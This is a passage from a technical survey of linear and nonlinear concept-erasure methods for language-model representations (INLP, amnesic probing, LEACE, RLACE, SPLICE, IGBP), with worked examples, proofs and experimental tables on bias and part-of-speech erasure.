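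They added two controls, because accuracy could fall for other reasons. In the first, they removed the same number of random directions, since deleting hundreds of directions will damage a model whatever information they contain. In the second, they gave the correct labels for the erased property back to the model and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage. If it doesn't, INLP has also removed something else, perhaps a correlated property, such as a word's position in the sentence when the erased property is its grammatical role.

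| Erased property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word prediction after erasure | after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
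| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The last two rows show why a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to what a model uses. The probe found the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the most common label, yet erasing this information slightly improved word prediction. Erasing part-of-speech information hurt word prediction far more than removing random directions did. When the test hid the target word from BERT, predictions of function words worsened most, and BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT uses grammatical role, part of speech and names to predict words, but not phrase boundaries, at least at this layer.

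The controls were not always conclusive. For grammatical role, restoring the labels raised accuracy to only 74%, so INLP had also removed something else. With the target word hidden, INLP removed 820 directions for the same property, more than the 768 dimensions, and accuracy fell to 4.7%, exactly as it did when the same number of random directions were removed.

### Why a probe uses a correlated feature

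Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe may use correlated features even when they don't make it more accurate. Researchers already expected a probe to use such features when they improve its accuracy.

They consider a hidden state with two separate parts, z = [z_m, z_p]. The features in z_m serve the main task, and those in z_p would change if the concept changed. The concept label y is +1 or −1. z_p alone separates the two classes perfectly, so a clean probe, w_p·z_p, needs no features from z_m.

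The result concerns max-margin training. The margin of a linear classifier is the distance from its boundary to the nearest example:

margin(w) = min over examples of y (w·z) / ‖w‖

Max-margin training chooses the w that maximizes this distance. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if it trains long enough on perfectly separable data.

The lemma looks at the examples nearest to the clean probe's boundary. If some linear function of z_m also predicts the concept label correctly on those examples, the max-margin probe has the form

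c(z) = w_p·z_p + w_m·z_m, with w_m ≠ 0

The correlation does not have to hold anywhere else in the data.

The proof tilts the clean probe slightly. Let ε be a unit vector such that ε·z_m has the right sign on all the nearest examples, and rotate the weights towards it by a small angle θ:

c_θ(z) = cos θ (w_p·z_p) + sin θ ‖w_p‖ (ε·z_m)

The tilt doesn't change the length of the weight vector. It shrinks the first term by a fraction of only about θ²/2, while the second term grows in proportion to θ, so a small enough tilt moves all the nearest examples further from the boundary. Other examples may move closer, but they started further away, and a small enough tilt leaves them outside the old margin. The margin therefore grows, so the clean probe cannot have been the max-margin one.

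### A fair classifier made unfair

An invented dataset of nurses and surgeons makes this concrete. Each person's hidden state has a gender coordinate g, which is positive for women, and a profession coordinate m, which is positive for nurses. Most of the women are nurses and most of the men are surgeons, and the exceptions happen to have more extreme gender coordinates:

| Group | g | m | Distance from the boundary, using g only | using 0.8g + 0.6m |
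|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women nurses | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Men surgeons | −1 | −0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Women surgeons | 3 | −0.75 | 3 | 1.95 |
| Men nurses | −3 | 0.75 | 3 | 1.95 |

Both probes identify everyone's gender correctly. The first has a margin of 1 and the second has a margin of 1.25, the largest possible here, so max-margin training produces the second.

INLP then projects out the direction with weights 0.8 on gender and 0.6 on profession. The new coordinates are:

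- g′ = 0.36g − 0.48m
- m′ = 0.64m − 0.48g

Suppose a classifier predicts "nurse" whenever the profession coordinate is positive. It is fair in the sense that it does not use gender. Before the projection, it predicts "nurse" for two new people with m = 0.5, a woman with g = 1 and a man with g = −1. After the projection, the woman's profession coordinate is 0.32 − 0.48 = −0.16 and the man's is 0.32 + 0.48 = 0.80, so the classifier predicts "surgeon" for her and "nurse" for him, and its prediction now depends on gender, which the projection was meant to remove.

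The projection maps the women nurses and the men surgeons to the same point, (0, 0), so no later step can separate them. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that further rounds of INLP cannot undo this mixing, because a projection has no inverse, and that each round that finds a new direction removes more of the hidden state. With only two coordinates, a second round would leave nothing. Real hidden states have hundreds of dimensions, so the damage from one round should be much smaller.

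Adversarial training can fail in a related way under similar assumptions. An encoder that keeps some of the concept can give the main task a larger margin than one that removes it, while the adversary's accuracy is exactly the same for both. Training then favours the encoder that keeps some of the concept, and the adversary's accuracy does not show that any remains.

### Erasing a concept the classifier never used

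These proofs assume neatly separated features, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without that assumption. They mostly used RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on three real datasets, and simple word vectors on a synthetic one:

- **MultiNLI.** The task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. The concept is whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never", which is more common in contradictions.
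- **Twitter-PAN16.** The task is to detect mentions of other users, and the concept is gender.
- **Twitter-AAE.** The task is to predict sentiment, and the concept is race. Elazar and Goldberg had used both collections of tweets.
- **Synthetic-Text.** The task is to detect number words such as "fifteen". The concept is the length of the text, which the researchers controlled by adding the word "pad" ten times.

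An eraser is hard to judge without knowing whether the classifier was already using the concept. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained each classifier on examples that all had the same value of the concept, such as tweets by women only, so that gender could not help it predict the task label. They froze each "clean" classifier and ran INLP on data where the task label and the concept label matched in a fraction κ of the examples. At κ = 0.5 the two labels are unrelated, and at κ = 1 they always match. A good eraser should not change a clean classifier's accuracy at any value of κ.

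On MultiNLI, INLP reduced task accuracy to 50%, the level of random guessing, for every κ except 0.5. On the two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60% whenever the labels were correlated. On the synthetic text, it eventually fell to 50% for every κ, and faster at higher values. Because the labels are uncorrelated at κ = 0.5, some of the damage on the synthetic text probably came from running INLP for too many rounds. Retraining the task classifier after each round did not prevent the loss of accuracy.

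Some of this damage is unavoidable. If κ is 0.8 and the task classifier is always right, its answers also predict the concept with 80% accuracy. INLP is supposed to continue until no linear classifier can predict the concept better than chance, so it has to break the task classifier. The same correlation can make a probe appear to detect a concept that isn't there. When Kumar and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of clean classifiers, the probes scored about 50% at κ = 0.5 but did better as κ rose, because they were picking up the task label. A deception probe could score well in the same way if the lies in its training data differ from the honest answers in some other respect.

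Stopping early, before accuracy falls much, can be harmful too. On the synthetic text, Kumar and colleagues could measure reliance on length by adding or removing the padding and seeing how much the classifier's predicted probability changed. At κ = 0.8, accuracy first dropped after about seven rounds. By then, changing the length shifted the probability by about 25%, more than before INLP started, so someone who stopped there to protect accuracy would have a classifier that relied on length more than the original did.

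Amnesic probing would lower these classifiers' accuracy, wrongly suggesting that they had used the concept. The random-direction control would not prevent this mistake, because INLP's directions carry more task information than random ones. Returning the concept labels might prevent it, because at κ = 0.8 they match only 80% of the task labels and cannot fully replace the lost features. But as κ approaches 1, the labels become an almost perfect substitute for those features, so this control becomes less likely to reveal the mistake.

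### The spuriousness score

In real text it is rarely possible to change the concept and leave everything else alone, as the padding words allowed. Kumar and colleagues therefore proposed a spuriousness score, which uses the minority examples S_min where the usual correlation is reversed, such as contradictions without a negation word. A classifier f that relies on negation words will do badly on these examples. The score compares its accuracy with that of a clean classifier:

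ψ(f) = |1 − Acc_f(S_min) / Acc*(S_min)|

If the clean classifier gets 90% of the minority examples right and f gets 63%, the score is 0.3. A score of zero means f does exactly as well as the clean classifier. The score is also positive if f does better than the clean classifier, which is reasonable because a classifier that overcorrects for the concept is still using it. On the synthetic text, the score correlated with the direct measurement at 0.83.

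By this measure, adversarial training reduced reliance on negation words in MultiNLI but left the score well above zero. It brought no significant improvement on the other three datasets. When applied to a clean MultiNLI classifier, adversarial training made the classifier rely on negation words it had previously ignored.

They propose a sanity check for any concept removal method, which is to apply it to a classifier that doesn't use the concept and confirm that the result still doesn't use it. INLP failed the check on the synthetic text, and adversarial training failed it on MultiNLI. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since an eraser that did nothing would pass.

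### More exact erasers

INLP removes so many directions that some collateral damage is to be expected, so one response is to use an eraser that removes fewer. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT tests. Mean projection removes one direction per class, based on the differences between class means, and LEACE removes about as many. The *LEACE* paper had also tested how much larger language models depend on part of speech, but without the full set of controls. The table gives word prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% before erasure, with the result for the same number of random directions in brackets:

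| Erased property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

In two of the three INLP tests, random removal did more damage than targeted removal, so by the method's own rule those two tests provide no evidence that BERT uses the property. INLP also needed 765 directions for fine-grained parts of speech, compared with 585 in the original study, which shows how much its results vary between runs. With the newer erasers, targeted removal did more damage than random removal for all three properties, so Elazar and colleagues were probably right that BERT uses them. But INLP greatly exaggerated how much. Erasing fine-grained parts of speech caused a drop of almost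 80 percentage points with INLP and 23 to 29 with the newer erasers.

Correlated labels remain a problem even if we remove fewer directions. Suppose the invented dataset contains 80 female nurses, 20 female surgeons, 80 male surgeons and 20 male nurses. The difference between the women's mean and the men's mean is then (2.8, 0.9), which points partly along profession, though less than the max-margin probe does. Linear guardedness requires equal class means, so any projection that achieves it must remove this direction.

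Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, accept this constraint but propose a different projection, SPLICE. Projections that remove the same direction can move the points in many different ways, depending on their slant. LEACE uses the slant that changes the hidden states least, while SPLICE uses one that leaves the covariance between the hidden states and a chosen task label unchanged.

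The tests used Llama models and professions linked to men by stereotype ("plumber") or by definition ("waiter", as opposed to "waitress"). In Llama 2 7B before erasure, each extra point on the stereotype scale multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.6, and each extra point on the factual scale multiplied them by 15.7. LEACE reduced these factors to 0.85 and 12.1, while SPLICE changed them to 0.79 and 24.3. SPLICE protected the factual information but strengthened the factual link well beyond its original level. In Llama 3 8B, the factual factor fell from 19.0 to 13.4 with SPLICE and to 7.7 with LEACE.

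Holstege and colleagues also prove that retraining a linear classifier on the projected hidden states without regularization (a penalty on large weights) leads to identical predictions for all projections that remove the same directions. SPLICE's choice of projection therefore matters only if the classifier stays frozen or is trained with regularization. SPLICE also requires the user to specify in advance which task to protect. More generally, *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* compares several families of methods and finds that all of them trade completeness (how thoroughly they change the target property) against selectivity (how little they affect anything else).

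### Balanced data and counterfactual pairs

Another remedy is to break the correlation in the probe's training data. Balancing the groups is enough for some erasers but not others. With equal numbers in all four groups of the invented dataset, the difference of means becomes (4, 0), which captures only gender. But the max-margin probe would not change, because it depends only on the positions of the examples nearest the boundary, and changing the group sizes does not move them.

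Training the probe within one profession works better in this case. Women nurses at (1, 0.75) and men nurses at (−3, 0.75) differ only in g, so m doesn't help the probe tell them apart. Ravfogel and colleagues' modified INLP loop trains probes this way, whereas Kumar and colleagues trained theirs on both task classes together. This method requires enough examples of each exception, and someone must first notice and label the correlated feature.

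Kumar and colleagues recommend using counterfactual data instead when the concept can be edited in the text. People or handwritten rules produce a second version of each text that changes the concept but keeps the rest of the meaning, and the model is then trained to give both versions the same hidden state. With good pairs, this should not remove features the task needs, but it covers only the aspects of the concept that the edits change. For fairness, they suggest it may be better to constrain the classifier's predictions than to try to remove the concept from its hidden states.

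### What the developers of INLP had claimed

Elazar, Ravfogel and Goldberg, who helped develop both INLP and amnesic probing, had already acknowledged part of this problem. In their 2020 paper on amnesic probing, they warned that the classifiers may rely on any feature that correlates with the label. They described the erased information as only an approximation of the abstract property and advised caution about causal interpretations. So they can fairly say they never presented INLP as a way to isolate the causes of a model's behaviour.

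That defence works better for INLP than for amnesic probing. INLP is meant to stop linear classifiers from predicting a concept, and it can succeed even if its probes use correlated features. Amnesic probing, however, is meant to show what information a model uses, and Elazar and colleagues called it a step towards causal attribution. Their conclusion that part of speech matters for word prediction depends on INLP having removed little else, an assumption that Kumar and colleagues' results undermine.

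## Exact linear erasure with few directions (2022–2023)

INLP removed 35 directions to hide gender in GloVe vectors and more than 700 to hide grammatical roles in BERT. Work from 2022 and 2023 showed that removing most of those directions was unnecessary. For a concept with two values, such as gender in these datasets, removing one direction is enough to prevent any linear predictor from achieving a lower convex loss than a constant guess, provided it is the right direction. INLP usually removes a different one.

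A small invented dataset shows why. Each hidden state has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. Both have mean 0 and variance 2, and their covariance is 1, so they tend to rise and fall together. There are two equally common classes, which differ only in the average of x₁ (0.5 in one class and −0.5 in the other):

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ = (1, 0)

A linear probe fitted by least squares has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹θ, which here gives w = (2, −1). As in the earlier two-coordinate case, the probe subtracts some of x₂ to cancel unrelated variation in x₁. INLP projects out w, and the difference of means becomes

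θ − ((w·θ) / (w·w)) w = (1, 0) − 0.4 (2, −1) = (0.2, 0.4)

The means still differ after the first round, so INLP runs a second. The first round put all the points on a single line, so the second moves every point to (0, 0). INLP has now removed both dimensions, although the concept shifted only one of them.

### A game between a probe and a projection

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, treated erasure as a game between two players. One player chooses a projection P that removes at most k directions, and the other chooses the weights v of a linear predictor:

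min over v, max over P, of the total loss Σ ℓ(yₙ, v·Pxₙ)

The projection should make even the best predictor trained on the projected data fail. INLP instead trains the best predictor on the current data and deletes its direction, without accounting for how well the next predictor will do.

For linear regression, removing the direction Xᵀy, the covariance between the hidden states and the labels, solves the game exactly. INLP's first direction is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, the same vector multiplied by an inverse covariance matrix. In the invented dataset, these directions are (1, 0) and (2, −1), and only removing the first erases the concept in one step.

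Logistic regression has no such formula. The search is also awkward because the average of two projections is generally not a projection. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore searched a larger, convex set of matrices that contains the projections. Their algorithm alternates between improving the predictor and changing the matrix to worsen its predictions. After each change to the matrix, the algorithm moves it back into this set. They called the method relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure, or RLACE.

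They tested it on the biographies, using BERT hidden states compressed to 300 dimensions, and retrained the linear profession classifier after each projection. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

| Eraser | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
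| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| RLACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |

Removing one direction with RLACE hid gender as well as removing a hundred with INLP, and it barely reduced accuracy on professions. Even with a hundred directions, RLACE did much less damage than INLP, so the choice of directions matters as well as their number. However, the TPR gap fell by only a quarter, and Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that there is no clear-cut link between how well a classifier can predict gender and how unfair its decisions are.

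On GloVe vectors, removing one direction with RLACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to almost 50%, while accuracy was still above chance after INLP had removed 20 directions. Nonlinear classifiers could still recover gender in over 90% of cases.

They also ran RLACE on the raw pixels of small photographs of faces. To stop a linear classifier from detecting glasses, the projection put something like sunglasses on every face. Erasing a concept makes the classes indistinguishable to a linear classifier, but it doesn't necessarily make the concept look absent.

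### Projecting out the difference of means

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) used a simpler method that needs no training. Their method, Mean Projection, projects out θ, the difference between the class means. In the invented dataset, it maps (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂). Both classes then have the same mean, and points move by an average squared distance of 2, the variance of x₁.

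They compared Mean Projection with INLP using a support vector machine, a max-margin classifier. The direction this classifier finds depends mainly on the points near the boundary, so projecting it out can leave most of the two classes well apart. Mean Projection instead uses the class means, which depend on every point. On GloVe vectors, a single Mean Projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on gender to 50.6%, a level that INLP took 14 rounds to reach. It also disturbed the vectors less. Among the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words, Mean Projection changed 8 and INLP 43.

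Haghighatkhah and colleagues also investigated why INLP had improved the vectors' agreement with human judgements of word similarity. On the test where INLP raised the correlation from 0.373 to 0.489, Mean Projection raised it only to 0.385. Mean Projection followed by 34 random projections gave an average correlation of 0.478, and random projections alone gave 0.447. Most of INLP's improvement came between rounds 8 and 14, when little linear gender information remained. The improvement therefore seems to come from having fewer dimensions, and INLP's later rounds behave much like random deletions.

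Mean Projection is sensitive to outliers. Suppose the data is one-dimensional, with nine points of class A at 1 and one at −9, and all ten points of class B at 0. Both means are 0, so Mean Projection removes nothing, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies 19 of the 20 points correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed replacing the mean with a kind of multidimensional median. They proved a lower bound on how many mistakes a linear classifier must then make, but this median is impractical to compute exactly for vectors with hundreds of dimensions.

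### Equal means and zero covariance

The proof in *LEACE* that linear guardedness requires equal class means, and that equal means are enough, is short.

Suppose the class means are equal, and take any linear predictor and any convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss within a class is at least as high as the loss of the average prediction for that class. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction for a class is its prediction at the class mean, which is the same for every class. A constant predictor that always outputs this value therefore does at least as well.

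Now suppose that two classes have different means, and that a share p of the examples is positive. The best constant guess for logistic regression gives every input the probability p. At that point, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

−p(1 − p)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

This is not zero, so a small step in the direction of μ⁺ − μ⁻ lowers the loss, and the constant guess is not the best linear predictor.

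The same vector appears in the covariance between the hidden state X and the label Z:

Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Equal means and zero covariance are therefore the same condition. An edit of the form r(x) = Px + b changes the covariance to P Cov(X, Z), so it guards the concept exactly when P maps Cov(X, Z) to zero. For a concept with k classes, the covariance spans at most k − 1 directions, and removing those directions is enough to guard it. The theorem also gives Mean Projection the proof of linear guardedness it had lacked.

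The guarantee covers only convex losses, so it does not rule out the outlier example, where the means are equal but the single coordinate has an AUROC of 0.9. It also covers only the data used to compute the means. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a logistic probe trained to its optimum on the same data used to fit LEACE must output a constant and score an AUROC of exactly 0.5. That score does not show whether the erasure holds on new data, so checking an eraser requires examples that were not used to fit it.

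### Whiten, project, unwhiten

The condition on P determines which directions must disappear, but not where the points end up. LEACE uses this freedom to make the average squared change as small as possible. With μ as the overall mean, the formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

W is the whitening matrix Σ^(−1/2), W⁺ is its inverse (or pseudoinverse), and Q is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that W Cov(X, Z) spans. The equivalent steps, for the point (2, 1) in the invented dataset, are:

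1. **Whiten.** Multiply by W, so that the data has variance 1 in every direction. The point moves to (1.37, 0.37), and the difference of means becomes (0.79, −0.21).
2. **Project.** Remove the part of the point that lies along the whitened difference of means. This leaves (0.18, 0.68).
3. **Unwhiten.** Multiply by W⁺ to return to the original coordinates. The point lands at (0.5, 1).

Mean Projection sets x₁ to zero, while LEACE replaces it with the best linear estimate from x₂. LEACE therefore moves every point (x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂), and the mean squared change is the average of (x₁ − x₂/2)², or 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The estimate from x₂ gives a linear predictor no information about the concept, because x₂ has the same average in both classes.

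For a two-valued concept in data with mean 0, the formulas for the three methods look very similar:

- INLP, one round: x − ((w·x) / (w·w)) w
- Mean Projection: x − ((θ·x) / (θ·θ)) θ
- LEACE: x − ((w·x) / (w·θ)) θ

LEACE measures the concept along the probe direction w but subtracts along the difference of means θ. In the example, LEACE and the first round of INLP move the points onto the same line. INLP moves each point to the nearest position on that line, which leaves the class means apart. LEACE moves each point parallel to θ, so both class means end up at (0, 0).

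| Eraser | (x₁, x₂) becomes | Difference of means left | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | ((x₁ + 2x₂)/5, (2x₁ + 4x₂)/5) | (0.2, 0.4) | 1.2 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 4 |
| Mean Projection | (0, x₂) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| LEACE | (x₂/2, x₂) | (0, 0) | 1.5 |

The last two rows contain the same information, since both depend only on x₂. The smaller edit still matters when the rest of the network stays frozen, because it keeps the hidden states closer to those the network was trained on.

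If the label of every input is known, a much smaller edit is possible. In the example, subtracting 0.5 from x₁ in one class and adding 0.5 in the other makes the means equal. The mean squared change is only 0.25, and the data keeps both dimensions. But an eraser usually has to work on inputs with unknown labels.

### Why INLP rounds do not count features

INLP's developers took its many rounds as evidence that gender is spread over dozens to hundreds of directions. The later RLACE paper, by several of the same researchers, rejected that reading because erasing one direction was enough. INLP also overcounts directions on the invented dataset, where it needs two rounds although the class means differ in only one coordinate, because the first probe's direction is not the difference of means.

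Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, proved the point more generally. They took two independent, normally distributed numbers, S and N, and let the label be the sign of S. The hidden state is

(S + aN, N)

When a = 0, one round of erasure is enough. Any other value of a requires two, even though S alone still determines the label and can be recovered by subtracting a times the second coordinate from the first. In simulations with large samples, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs with a = 0 and took at least two in every run with the other values tested. The number of rounds therefore depends on the coordinates in which the model stores the information, as well as on the probe and the stopping rule.

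People still use the number of directions as a measure of size. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) ran INLP on two language models until probe accuracy fell to chance, for traits such as refusal and emoji use. It reports 18 to 23 orthogonal directions aligned with each persona in a Llama model and 26 to 36 in a Qwen model. Those directions may be useful for steering, but the higher counts don't necessarily mean that Qwen stores personas in a richer way.

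The success of a one-direction eraser does not show how many features a model uses, because a two-valued label always has just one difference of means. Suppose a model stored three unrelated cues to deception in three coordinates, each one unit higher on average for deceptive answers. The difference of means would be the single vector (1, 1, 1), and removing it would guard the concept linearly even though there are three cues.

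*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) erased information about whether a model's answer was correct. In five language models, RLACE lowered the AUROC of a correctness probe to between 0.48 and 0.51, while 32 rounds of INLP left it between 0.58 and 0.75. The paper takes the RLACE result as confirmation that the low-dimensional subspace it had identified is necessary for detecting correctness. But with enough data, projecting out one direction would reduce a linear probe for any two-valued label to chance, however many features carried the label.

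### Part of speech and biographies

INLP and LEACE differ most in how many dimensions they remove when a concept has many classes. *LEACE* repeated amnesic probing on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and left no linear information about the tags.

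The choice of eraser also changed the conclusion about where BERT uses part of speech. Erasing it with INLP damaged word prediction most at layer 6. With LEACE, the damage was mild until layer 8 and largest at layer 11, even though linear probes detect part of speech best in earlier layers. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared BERT's hidden states before and after erasure. The average cosine similarity was 0.31 after INLP removed grammatical role, and at least 0.89 after LEACE removed each of the three properties they tested.

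On the biographies, LEACE was the only one of three erasers to bring gender accuracy all the way down to chance with a small edit. RLACE came close but took roughly a hundred times as long to run. *LEACE* also reports what happened to a profession classifier:

| | Profession accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After erasure, same classifier | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After erasure, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

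Erasure more than halved the gap, but refitting the classifier on the erased hidden states reversed about two thirds of that reduction. This left the gap a fifth smaller than it was originally, similar to the one-quarter reduction that RLACE achieved with a retrained classifier.

A result from He and colleagues helps explain the rebound. Suppose that 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses, and that everyone else is a surgeon. If men and women in the same profession had the same mean hidden state, the overall difference between women and men would be

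(0.8 − 0.2)(mean of nurses − mean of surgeons)

Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so nurses and surgeons would also need the same mean, and no linear classifier could distinguish them better than a constant guess. Therefore, whenever gender and profession are correlated, an eraser that guards gender overall and keeps a linear signal for profession must leave linear gender differences within professions, which a refitted classifier can use.

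Removing gender within each profession seems to work better. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues projected out a separate difference of means for each of the 28 professions, the gap for BERT fell by 52%. The within-profession version of INLP reduced it by 64%. The set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison with LEACE, but the 0.084 figure is not reliable for a developer who expects anyone to retrain a classifier.

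### Scrubbing every layer

Erasing a concept at one layer of a language model does not keep it out of the next. LEACE removes only linear information, and later layers can turn what is left into a linear signal again. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), for example, applied LEACE to a measure of an object's spatial extent after the astronomy model's first block. By the end of the next attention step, a linear probe explained 90.9% of the variance in that measure, compared with 91.2% without erasure.

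*LEACE* proposes concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer. It isn't enough to fit all the erasers on the original model and switch them on together, because each edit changes the hidden states that later layers receive. Scrubbing instead works through the model in order:

1. Fit LEACE to the hidden states at the first layer.
2. Apply it, and pass the edited hidden states to the next layer.
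3. Fit a new eraser there, and repeat until the last layer.

INLP is too destructive for this because using it at several layers reduces a model's output to gibberish. LEACE also failed at first in some models, where the hidden states grew until the calculation failed, because its slanted projection can lengthen a vector, as when it maps (0, 2) to (1, 2) in the invented dataset. The LEACE researchers solved this by blending in just enough of an orthogonal projection to stop the total variance from growing. Both projections map the covariance with the label to zero, so any blend of them does too, and the guarantee still holds.

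They scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven language models, using about four million tokens to fit the erasers and the same number to test them. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same size at every layer, drawing a new one for each batch. They also tried spectral attribute removal (SAL), which removes the same covariance directions as LEACE but by orthogonal projection. For a two-valued concept, SAL is identical to Mean Projection. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. The last column is for a baseline that uses only token frequencies.

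| Model | No edit | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
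| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Random removal barely changed the loss, while removing part of speech at least doubled it in every model. *LEACE* concludes that language models rely heavily on linear part-of-speech information, and that an experiment with SAL alone would have exaggerated this reliance.

The LEACE figures probably exaggerate it too. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models did worse than the baseline that ignores context. A model that had lost only the distinction between nouns and verbs could still predict from token frequencies, so scrubbing must have done other damage. As in amnesic probing, the random control cannot rule out damage to correlated features that the model needs.

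The LEACE paper calls for further tests on much narrower concepts, to see whether scrubbing them changes a model's behaviour in the expected way. It also suggests scrubbing a concept during training, so that the model would have to learn its task without it. The paper leaves open whether training would get around this constraint by storing the concept in a completely nonlinear form.

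## What survives linear erasure (2020–2026)

LEACE and Mean Projection achieve linear guardedness, but a nonlinear classifier can sometimes still recover the erased class. For example, suppose the data consists of four equally common points at the corners of a square, with class A at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and class B at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both class means are already at (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. Yet the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every point in A and −1 for every point in B, so it identifies the class perfectly.

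A straight line can still classify three of the four points correctly, because the guarantee is about loss, not accuracy. For example, the score x₁ + x₂ − 1 is positive only at (1, 1), so a classifier that answers A when the score is positive and B otherwise is wrong only at (−1, −1). The score there is −3, and a convex loss penalizes such a confident error heavily. If the logistic function turns these scores into probabilities, the average log loss is 1.00, compared with 0.69 for always guessing 50%.

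A nonlinear classifier can compute the product directly. A linear classifier with several outputs can recover the class through its predictions, and a linear probe can often recover it within a subgroup of the data.

### Erasers for nonlinear information

Linear classifiers could not recover gender from GloVe vectors after INLP, but a small neural network still did so with 85.0% accuracy. Researchers have since tried several ways to hide such information from nonlinear classifiers too.

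Kernelized erasure, from 2022, maps the hidden states into a larger space of nonlinear features and then trains a projection against a predictor, as RLACE does. With the four points, adding x₁x₂ as a third coordinate would make the class a linear concept, and the eraser could project that coordinate out. But x₁ and x₂ would remain, and another classifier could multiply them to recover the class. Similarly, real kernelized erasers hide a concept from classifiers that use the same kernel, but the protection does not transfer to other nonlinear classifiers, as Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) point out in *Shielded Representations*.

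Iskander and colleagues propose a generalization of INLP called iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP). Each round trains a small neural network f, whose output is positive for one class and negative for the other, and moves every hidden state x towards the boundary where f is zero:

x′ = x − (f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²) ∇f(x)

If f is linear, its gradient is the weight vector w, and the formula becomes INLP's projection. The networks used here are linear within each of many small regions, and the step moves x to where the boundary would be if the linear function in x's region applied everywhere. The next round trains a new network on the moved points. Using the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss would work less well, because that gradient is almost zero for the examples whose gender is easiest to predict.

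They compared the erasers using newly trained nonlinear probes. They used a support vector machine with a radial kernel for GloVe, and a neural network with two hidden layers for BERT's hidden states on the biographies and another network's hidden states on the tweets.

| Eraser | Gender in word vectors | Gender in biographies | Race in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.3% | 75.7% |
| INLP | 94.4% | 95.8% | 62.3% |
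| RLACE | 92.5% | 98.6% | 61.9% |
| Kernelized erasure | 96.2% | 97.4% | 73.6% |
| IGBP | 69.9% | 69.7% | 56.5% |

IGBP removed far more gender information than the other three erasers, but both gender probes still did much better than chance. On the biographies, it reduced the TPR gap from 0.156 to 0.099 and lowered profession accuracy by about one percentage point. The other erasers left a gap of about 0.135.

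The INLP result for word vectors is surprising because a radial-kernel classifier did no better than chance in the original INLP experiment on the same data. Different kernel settings or a different number of rounds may explain the discrepancy. If one nonlinear probe fails to recover a concept, that is weak evidence that the concept is gone.

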